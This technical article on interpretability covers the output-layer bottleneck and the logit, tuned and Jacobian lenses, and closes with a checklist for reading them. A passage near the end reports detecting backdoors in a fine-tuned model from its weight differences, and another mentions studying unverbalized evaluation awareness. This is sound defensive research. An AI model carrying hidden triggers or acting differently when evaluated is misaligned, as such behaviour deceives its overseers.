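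Grivas and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 has no unreachable tokens is more credible than the informal analysis's result. Their test lets each coordinate of the hidden state range from −100 to 100, while the informal analysis's published code allows only −1 to 1. When each token has its own constant, a range that narrow can make a reachable token look unreachable. The coordinates of a normalised vector have a mean square of 1, so some of them nearly always fall outside the narrower range.

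Neither test checks whether the network ever produces the required hidden state. It probably does not for an under-trained token, since training never rewarded the model for predicting it.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that the rank limit alone does not restrict which token can rank first in a model with two or more hidden dimensions. They place all rows of the unembedding matrix at different points on a circle of radius 1 and set the hidden state to α w_i, where w_i is token i's row. Token i then has the highest logit, and its probability rises from 1/V towards 1 as α grows from 0. A trained model can still have unreachable tokens, because the proof shows only that a suitable matrix exists. Grivas and colleagues check the matrices that training produced.

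Two dimensions would still be impractical. With 50,000 tokens evenly spaced on the circle, neighbouring rows have a cosine of 0.999999992, so α would have to be in the hundreds of millions for one token to get most of the probability. In thousands of dimensions, it is possible to keep every cosine at or below 0.1. An α of 16 then gives the chosen token at least about 90 per cent of the probability, even among 200,000 tokens.

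The order of the remaining tokens is much more constrained. Three tokens have six possible orders, but the one-dimensional toy model can produce only two of them (B, A, C and its reverse). Grivas and colleagues show that four tokens in two dimensions can appear in at most 12 of 24 orders. The weights determine which orders are possible, but not how many. A token's rank in second or third place may therefore depend on the position of its row as well as on the context, just as A always comes second in the toy model.

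### What the output layer does to gradients

*Lost in Backpropagation* mainly argues that part of the gradient is lost at the unembedding matrix W during training. At each position, the gradient for the logits has V numbers, one prediction error per token. The layers below W receive only the gradient for the hidden state, which is the sum of W's rows weighted by these errors and so has d numbers. Any part of the logit gradient that is perpendicular to all d columns of W never reaches those layers.

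Godey and Artzi measured how much of the gradient is lost on 10,000 web documents in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. The lost part has 95 to 99 per cent of the full gradient's length. It is perpendicular to the surviving part, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the full gradient. The surviving part therefore has between √(1 − 0.99²), or 14 per cent, and √(1 − 0.95²), or 31 per cent, of the full length. These figures agree with the cosines they report between the surviving part and the full gradient, which are mostly 0.1 to 0.3.

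A random matrix would preserve about as much. With 128,000 tokens, a random subspace of 4,096 dimensions keeps √(4,096/128,000), or 18 per cent, of a vector's length on average. A matrix designed to preserve the gradient could keep more, since fewer than 1,000 directions captured 70 per cent of the gradient in Pythia-1B.

To measure the effect on learning, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters each, all with the same transformer layers of width 4,096. They built each output matrix as the product of two matrices, whose shared inner width ranged from 32 to 4,096 across the models.

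| Inner width | Average benchmark score after 11 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0 |
| 256 | 49.1 |
| 1,024 | 50.4 |
| 2,048 | 50.5 |
| 4,096 | 50.8 |

The widest model reached the narrowest model's final loss after 700 million tokens, about 16 times faster. But most of the gain in benchmark scores came below a width of 256, and a narrow output matrix also restricts the distributions a model can express. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

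In a second experiment, every text in an artificial language repeats one random symbol, so the model only has to copy it. A 576-dimensional model can in principle do this for a vocabulary of any size. It learned the task with small vocabularies but failed with 131,072 symbols at every learning rate tested. Scarce data could explain part of the failure. Each symbol appeared about 300 times in training, but because each text was 64 symbols long, those appearances came from only about five texts, compared with more than 600 for a vocabulary of 1,024.

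In later work on copying, Godey and Artzi added a second output path that points to earlier tokens in the text and so bypasses much of the compression. With this path, models with 1.7 billion parameters reached the same loss 1.25 to 2 times faster. They also predicted tokens better even where they hardly used the path. This supports the gradient explanation, though a ready-made copying mechanism may also help for other reasons.

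In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi list the tokens, besides the correct one, that the surviving gradient reinforces most in GPT-2 models for the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." This example is the part of the paper that is most informative about neighbours.

| Correct token | Other tokens the surviving gradient reinforces or affects strongly |
|---|---|
| "Wayne" | variants of "Wayne", "Rooney", "Bruce", "Arkham", "Detroit" |
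| "May" | variants of "May", other months, "Might", "Must", "Maya", "Mayhem" |
| "1907" | nearby years, "metry", "amon", "Continued" |

These are nearly neighbour lists. Multiplying a vector by W (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ gives the part that survives. Apart from centring and a constant factor, this matrix contains the dot products between the whitened rows of W, so the column for the correct token ranks other tokens by their whitened similarity to that token. The predicted probabilities change the order somewhat.

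The nearest-neighbour lists show what tokens share in a real matrix. Most of the overlap follows use or meaning, some follows spelling, and some, such as "metry" for 1907, has no visible reason. The overlap is also the same in every context. Even when "May" is a month in a date, the gradient also raises the logit of "Might", because both senses of "May" share one row.

The compression does not directly pull unrelated rows together, because it applies only to the gradient passed back to the earlier layers. The gradient for row i is (p_i − 1[y = i]) h, which depends on token i's full prediction error. The compression affects the rows only through the hidden states that the earlier layers learn to produce.

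### The claim that "owl" and "087" are entangled

According to a 2025 proposal, the bottleneck entangles some pairs of unrelated tokens, such as "owl" and the number "087", by forcing them to share subspaces in the unembedding layer. Making one token in an entangled pair more probable also makes the other more probable.

The evidence was mostly that "087" in a text made "owl" more probable at a later position. A critic objected that this does not test the output layer. The effect passes through the input embedding of "087" and every layer of the network, any of which could create the link. The critic suggested three more direct tests:

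- Ask the model to repeat "owl" and see whether, at that position, "087" is more probable than other numbers.
- Compare the cosine between the rows of "owl" and "087" with the cosines between "owl" and other numbers.
- Remove the difference between "owl" and another animal from the embedding of "087", and check whether the link to "owl" weakens relative to that animal.

The first two tests concern the unembedding matrix, but both need a baseline for chance. Suppose a vocabulary has a token for each of the 1,000 three-digit strings, and its unembedding rows are random vectors of equal length in 2,880 dimensions. The number closest to "owl" would have a cosine of about 0.06 with it. Moving the hidden state along the row for "owl" far enough to raise its logit by 10 would raise that number's logit by 0.6, which multiplies its odds against a typical number by about 1.8. Every animal would have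 a number like this, so finding that the best match out of 1,000 scores above average doesn't show that the two tokens are related beyond chance.

Nor does the rank limit force this particular link. To raise the logit of "owl" without changing that of "087", the network can move the hidden state along

w_owl − (w_owl · w_087 / ‖w_087‖²) w_087

which is perpendicular to the row for "087". It can protect up to d − 1 tokens in this way, as long as their rows and the row for "owl" are linearly independent. It cannot protect all 200,000 at once, so some tokens must move along with "owl", but the limit does not determine which.

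Comparing models trained from different random starting values would show whether the overlap between "owl" and "087" is an accident. This check matters most for neighbours whose cosine is near the chance level. Lack of space alone doesn't explain a cosine far above that level, which more likely comes from shared contexts or, for rare tokens, too little training.

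## Reading hidden states through the vocabulary

The logit lens turns a hidden state from the middle of the network into a ranked list of tokens. Researchers often read the top tokens as the concepts the model is processing at that point, but the ranking also depends on the unembedding matrix. Tokens with similar rows in this matrix get similar logits, so a single component of the hidden state can put several related words near the top.

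### From a hidden state to a list of tokens

Each block of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives. With x_ℓ for the vector after block ℓ and F_k for the output of block k, the vector after the last of L blocks is

x_L = x_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + … + F_L

The logit lens drops every term after x_ℓ and scores the tokens as if block ℓ were the last:

z_i = w_i · norm(x_ℓ)

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, including its gain. To use the lens, one runs the model on a text, saves x_ℓ at the position of interest, computes these logits, applies the softmax and sorts the tokens by probability.

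*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) credits the method to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2 in 2020. The distributions read from successive layers approached the final one fairly steadily. For example, after the text "GPT-3, an aut", an earlier layer favoured the continuation "oreceptor", but the model's final prediction was "oregressive".

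*PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the token ranking. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore treats a high lens score only as evidence that the hidden state is aligned with a token, and changes the hidden state to test whether the model uses this information.

### Earlier layers and the tuned lens

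During training, only the last block's vector goes into the unembedding matrix, so earlier layers are free to encode the same information along other directions. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance matrices of two layers' hidden states are less similar the further apart the layers are. The logit lens gave poor results for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In a tied model, this may happen because the token's input vector is also its row in the unembedding matrix, so the token starts with a high logit and keeps it until the network overwrites that vector.

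The logit lens also favours some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging each token's probability over many positions, for both the lens and the model's final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. The same divergence between the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B is only 0.0068 bits.

Their tuned lens adds a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned offset b_ℓ for each layer:

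z_i = w_i · norm(A_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training starts with A_ℓ as the identity matrix and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ over 250 steps to bring the lens's distribution closer to the model's final one, leaving the model unchanged. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and was much less biased. Belrose and colleagues edited the hidden states to remove the directions that most influenced the tuned lens. This tended to have a disproportionately large effect on the model's output, which is evidence that the lens relies on some of the same directions as the model.

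The choice of lens does not always matter. In an exploratory check with one random seed, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens and found no sign of a significant change in its results. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) avoids the least reliable readouts by applying the logit lens only to the last ten layers.

The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output. If an early layer contains information that predicts the answer, the lens can learn to show the answer instead of the intermediate step the layer is computing.

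### Comparing three lenses

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. They compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with their own Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-lens uses the average effect that a small change to the hidden state at one position t has on the last layer, at that position and all later positions t′:

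J_ℓ = average of ∂x_L(t′) / ∂x_ℓ(t) over texts and positions t′ ≥ t

z_i = w_i · norm(J_ℓ x_ℓ)

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. Averaging over a thousand texts keeps the effects a direction has in most contexts and removes those specific to one text.

The comparison used six kinds of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the predicted answer. In one example, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the lower ones. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the network's depth onwards.

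| Depth in the network | Typical readouts |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | No lens gives a meaningful list |
| 38–58% | The J-lens begins to show intermediate concepts, but the logit lens mostly does not |
| 62–92% | The logit lens shows many of them too, while the tuned lens mostly shows the coming output |
| Last few layers | All three show the next-token prediction |

The J-lens recovered the intermediate concepts best for all six kinds of prompts, although its lead over the logit lens was modest for two of them, and the tuned lens came last. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, while the J-lens was worst through most of the network. The best lens therefore depends on whether one wants to predict the output or find the steps leading to it. Gurnee and colleagues still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

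They also tested the directions behind the readouts. Removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction on the multi-step questions. Exchanging one concept for another also changed the answer more often with J-lens directions. To make this exchange, they put the two tokens' lens vectors in the columns of a matrix V and computed

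c = (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ x_ℓ

They then swapped the two numbers in c and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The factor (VᵀV)⁻¹ prevents the swap from counting the overlap between the two vectors twice. In one test, the model had chosen soccer when asked to think of a sport. After they swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby", it answered "Rugby".

Some of this advantage is built into the method, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on later layers. A twofold difference in effect does not support the claim in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that directions from the other two lenses are largely useless for interventions. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the averaging favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay similar across contexts. Such a direction may account for very little of the variance in the hidden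 states.

### Grouping variants before ranking

All three lenses end with the same unembedding matrix. The J-lens vector for token i is J_ℓᵀ w_i, so two tokens with identical rows in that matrix also have identical J-lens vectors. The same holds for the tuned lens, whose vector for token i is A_ℓᵀ w_i. A better lens can change how much two tokens' vectors overlap at a given layer, but the scores of variants with similar rows will still tend to rise together.

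Suppose a readout begins with these five tokens:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| " table" | 0.15 |
| " run" | 0.12 |
| " Run" | 0.09 |
| "run" | 0.08 |
| " running" | 0.07 |

The top token is " table", but the three variants of "run" have a combined probability of 0.29, or 0.36 with the inflection " running". These four forms of "run" among the five tokens count as one piece of evidence for that word, not four, because the component that raises the score of " run" also raises the scores of tokens with similar rows.

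Adding up only the forms in the top five would be unfair to "table", whose other variants may come just below. Suppose "Table", "table" and " Table" have probabilities of 0.05 each, and all remaining forms of both words are negligible. The winner then depends on the rule:

| Rule | "table" | "run" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank single tokens | 0.15 | 0.12 | "table" |
| Add the variants in the top five | 0.15 | 0.29 | "run" |
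| Add all variants | 0.30 | 0.29 | "table" |
| Add all variants and inflections | 0.30 | 0.36 | "run" |
| Take the most probable form | 0.15 | 0.12 | "table" |

Studies differ in how they score a word or name that corresponds to several tokens. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds the probabilities of "red", "Red", " red" and " Red" in a model's final output. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) takes the larger of the probabilities with and without a leading space. *Silent Dissent* (2026) takes the first token of each main word in a name and uses the best rank among those tokens, for both the logit lens and the J-lens.

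At the last layer, the sum is the probability that the next token is one of the forms. The maximum suits a position where only one form fits, such as directly after an opening quotation mark. The best rank favours names with many tokens. In a random ordering of 200,000 tokens, a single token has a 0.05 per cent chance of landing in the top 100, and a name with four tokens has about a 0.2 per cent chance. Taking the best rank over many layers raises these chances further.

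Sums also favour words with many variants. A fair baseline is the combined probability of an equally large group of random tokens with similar frequencies. With logits, the equivalent of adding probabilities is

z_group = log Σ_(i in group) exp(z_i)

Three equally strong variants therefore raise a word's score by log 3, or about 1.1. Adding the logits themselves would triple the score and make it meaningless.

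The `canon` function from the labelling code can group the variants. Here h is the normalised hidden state, W is the original unembedding matrix, and `tokens` lists the vocabulary in the same order as the rows:

```python
p = torch.softmax(W @ h, dim=0)
total = {}
for i, token in enumerate(tokens):
    name = canon(token) or token
    total[name] = total.get(name, 0) + p[i].item()
ranking = sorted(total, key=total.get, reverse=True)
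```

`or token` keeps punctuation marks in separate groups, since `canon` reduces all of them to an empty string. Grouping by dictionary base form instead would include inflections. Words that the tokenizer splits need a manual check. In the J-lens readouts of Gurnee and colleagues, "blackmail" appeared only as "black" and "ext", so a sum for the colour black could include evidence for blackmail. Similarly, "photosynthesis" appeared only as "phot".

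The scoring rule can decide whether a readout seems to contain any information. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the J-lens to predict whether a model will emit a certain marker. It reports the same metric as in the separation test, where 0.5 is chance. Over four benchmarks, the median was 0.531 with a scoring method taken from Anthropic and 0.717 with one called the extended lexicon difference. It's best to choose the rule before looking at the results and to report the results under at least one other rule.

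### Synonyms and other overlapping tokens

Grouping by spelling and grammar leaves synonyms, opposites and category members as separate entries, but these can also appear on the list because of a single component of the hidden state. Suppose the centred rows of " run" and " jog" have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.3. If the hidden state contains only a multiple of the row for " run", and " run" has a centred logit of 10, then " jog" has a centred logit of 3. This makes " jog" exp(3), or about 20, times as probable as a token whose centred row is perpendicular to that of " run". " jog" could therefore appear near the top even though nothing in the hidden state is specific to jogging.

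To see what remains of " jog", one can subtract the part of its logit that " run" explains:

z_jog − (w_jog · w_run / ‖w_run‖²) z_run

If the logit of " jog" is 3.2, subtracting the 3.0 due to its overlap with " run" leaves 0.2. Subtracting the overlap with " jog" from the logit of " run" leaves 9.0, so a component along " run" explains nearly all of both logits. If the logit of " jog" is 7, the remainders are 4.0 for " jog" and 7.9 for " run", so something else in the hidden state also raises " jog". This could be a component along a third word, such as " sprint".

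Gurnee and colleagues handle many tokens at once with a sparse decomposition, which approximates the hidden state as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. A token gets a large weight only if its vector accounts for part of the hidden state that the other selected vectors do not. The selected tokens are therefore usually less redundant than the highest-scoring tokens. But when vectors overlap, a small change in the hidden state may replace one synonym with another.

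In one of their examples, they asked the model to silently count the characters in each line of a text. After a line with 40 characters, the J-lens showed "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". It is hard to tell whether the extra numbers appeared because the model's count was uncertain or because numbers of similar size have similar rows. One could compare this list with the readout for a text that states the number forty. If the same numbers appear with the same relative strengths, the similarity between rows is the simpler explanation.

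### Row length, frequency and cosine

A token's logit is proportional to the length of its row, so long rows have an advantage when the hidden state has little to do with any token. For a hidden state with a random direction, the logit of token i varies around zero with a standard deviation of

‖w_i‖ ‖h‖ / √d

Suppose 2,000 of 200,000 rows are twice as long as the rest. About 52 tokens will then have logits more than four standard deviations above zero, using the standard deviation for the shorter rows, and about 46 of those tokens will have long rows. Long rows will therefore make up 88 per cent of the top of the list, although they are only 1 per cent of the vocabulary. They will dominate the bottom in the same way.

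Whether this favours frequent tokens depends on the model. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* reports that in the untied OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps, output row length increased with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a collection of English text, then decreased for the most frequent tokens. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found the opposite trend under standard Adam, so one has to measure how row length varies with frequency before blaming row length for a common word in a readout.

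Frequent tokens can also have an advantage because of the average hidden state. With m_ℓ for the average of norm(x_ℓ) over a large sample of text, each token has an average lens logit of w_i · m_ℓ, whatever the current text is. At the last layer, this term is part of the model's prediction. At earlier layers, m_ℓ may point in a different direction and favour different tokens, which could account for much of the bias in GPT-Neo. Subtracting the average shows what the current context adds:

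w_i · (norm(x_ℓ) − m_ℓ)

The tuned lens corrects the average with its offset b_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing this offset in the first third of the network made the tuned lens's readouts almost identical to those of the logit lens. The tuned lens's better predictions at those layers therefore came almost entirely from the offset, which is the same for every text.

Replacing logits with cosines removes the effect of row length, but the resulting ranking can differ from the model's predictions. For h = (2, 1), the rows (3, 0) and (1, 0.5) have logits of 6 and 2.5, while their cosines with h are 0.89 and 1. The model would predict the first token, but the second ranks higher by cosine. Cosines can help identify long rows that appear in every list, but a cosine ranking should not be presented as the model's prediction.

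Cosines between lens vectors are also a poor measure of how well two lenses agree. In the first third of the network, corresponding vectors of the logit lens and the tuned lens had cosines of around 0.9, but the two lenses almost never had the same top token because the cosine ignores the offset. In the next layers, the cosines between the J-lens and the logit lens rose from near zero to about 0.7, but the top tokens of these two lenses still rarely matched. At a cosine of 0.7, about half of each vector's squared length comes from its component perpendicular to the other vector.

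### Directions the output matrix barely reads

A component of the hidden state can be large and still hardly change any logit. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix finds such components. It gives d perpendicular directions, each with a singular value equal to the length of the vector of logit changes caused by moving the hidden state one unit along that direction. Moving along a direction with a singular value near zero has little effect on the logits.

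Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix fall almost to zero at around the 755th of 768 directions. Some neurons in the last layer write almost entirely to the remaining directions. These "entropy neurons" have unusually large output weights, which weight decay would normally shrink if they were not useful.

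Some neurons change the model's confidence through the final normalisation. Suppose the vector before normalisation has length 10, and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 7.5 along directions the unembedding matrix ignores. The total length rises to 12.5. The normalisation divides by this larger length, so every logit shrinks to 80 per cent of its previous value. If two tokens' logits differed by 5, the difference is now 4, and the odds between them fall from about 148 to 1 to about 55 to 1. The order of the tokens is the same, but the model is less confident.

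To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens of web text, both with the normalisation scale free to change and with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the loss was similar in both cases. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B.

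The logit lens would give a ranked list of tokens even for the output of an entropy neuron, because any vector produces a ranking. The differences between the logits would be tiny, so a readout should report their spread as well as the top tokens. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) argues that weakly read directions matter more than their small singular values suggest. When the hidden state comes from an earlier layer, later blocks can also read directions that the unembedding matrix ignores.

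Stolfo and colleagues found another group of neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They studied these in Pythia-410M, whose predictions move towards the overall token frequencies when the model is uncertain. A list full of common words may therefore reflect the model's uncertainty.

A readout can also miss information that the network has not encoded in a form close to any token. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model met this requirement by predicting "unacceptable", but the J-lens did not show "adjective" or "adj" anywhere in the passage. When they instead asked the model which part of speech would come next, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions.

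They also split vectors for whole concepts into a sparse sum of J-lens vectors and a remainder. The sparse part typically contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping concepts in the sparse part put the intended word among the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swaps in the remainder. A short vocabulary list can therefore capture most of what determines the model's output while leaving out most of the vector's variance.

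### Reading weights through the vocabulary

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) applies the same projection to a network's weights, which doesn't require running the network on any text. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer has a key vector, whose dot product with the incoming vector determines how active the neuron is, and a value vector, which the neuron adds to the hidden state in proportion to its activity. Dar and colleagues multiply both vectors by the embedding matrix and read the tokens with the highest scores. Most of their examples come from GPT-2 medium.

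Value vectors and key vectors need different treatment. A value vector v is a change to the hidden state, so w_i · v is its direct contribution to token i's logit, apart from normalisation. A key vector k scores hidden states, as an unembedding row does, so w_i · k depends on the choice of coordinates. The scores W (WᵀW)⁻¹ k do not depend on that choice and, with all tokens included, describe the key exactly. But Dar and colleagues found that the top entries of these scores represented the whole vector poorly, so they used the simpler dot products w_i · k.

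They also leave out normalisation, on the grounds that it changes only the length of an update. But the learned gain can also change the direction, and length alone can affect the output, as it does with entropy neurons. A reading of weights is therefore most reliable for late-layer value vectors with the gain folded in.

Projecting weight changes onto the vocabulary can also make them readable. When Dar and colleagues did this after training GPT-2 to classify film reviews, they got words that express opinions about films. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, use a similar method to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger activates. They compare a backdoored version of Qwen3.5-4B with the original, take the strongest directions of the weight difference in each layer, and check how high a word for the hidden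 behaviour ranks.

Replacing the logit lens with the J-lens improved the word's median rank over the layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank after combining all layers, because the J-lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. Finding the same token in twenty layers therefore doesn't count as twenty separate findings, just as finding five variants doesn't count as five. The J++-lens, a refined version, averages the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of hidden states and weights the clusters by how well their readouts work. It improved the rank in all 12 settings and put a target word among the first ten tokens in 11 of them.

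Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were misleading. Refusal words in one backdoored model looked like a sign of the backdoor until the researchers compared it with its control. A method for finding triggers also ranked the trigger just as high in a control model, which had no backdoor. A random baseline would have missed both problems, because the tokens did reflect the training data even though they did not indicate a backdoor.

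### A checklist for published readings

| Point | What researchers should report | Problem to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | The model, the layer, the lens, and whether the embeddings are tied | Input embeddings used for an untied model's output, or input tokens mistaken for predictions |
| Preparation | How they handled the final normalisation, untrained tokens and the average hidden state | Missing gain, junk tokens, or the same words at the top for every text |
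| Measure | Logits or cosines, and the spread of the scores as well as the ranks | A ranking based on tiny differences, or a cosine ranking described as a prediction |
| Grouping | The rule for variants, inflections and split words, chosen before seeing the results | Variants or neighbouring layers counted as separate findings, or a conclusion that changes with the rule |
| Random baseline | Readouts of random vectors with the same covariance as the hidden states, of unrelated texts and, for fine-tuned models, of a control model | A few coherent lists selected from many |
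| Intervention | The effect of removing or exchanging the proposed concept, compared with a random direction of equal length and with a close synonym | A claim that the model uses a concept, based only on a high rank |
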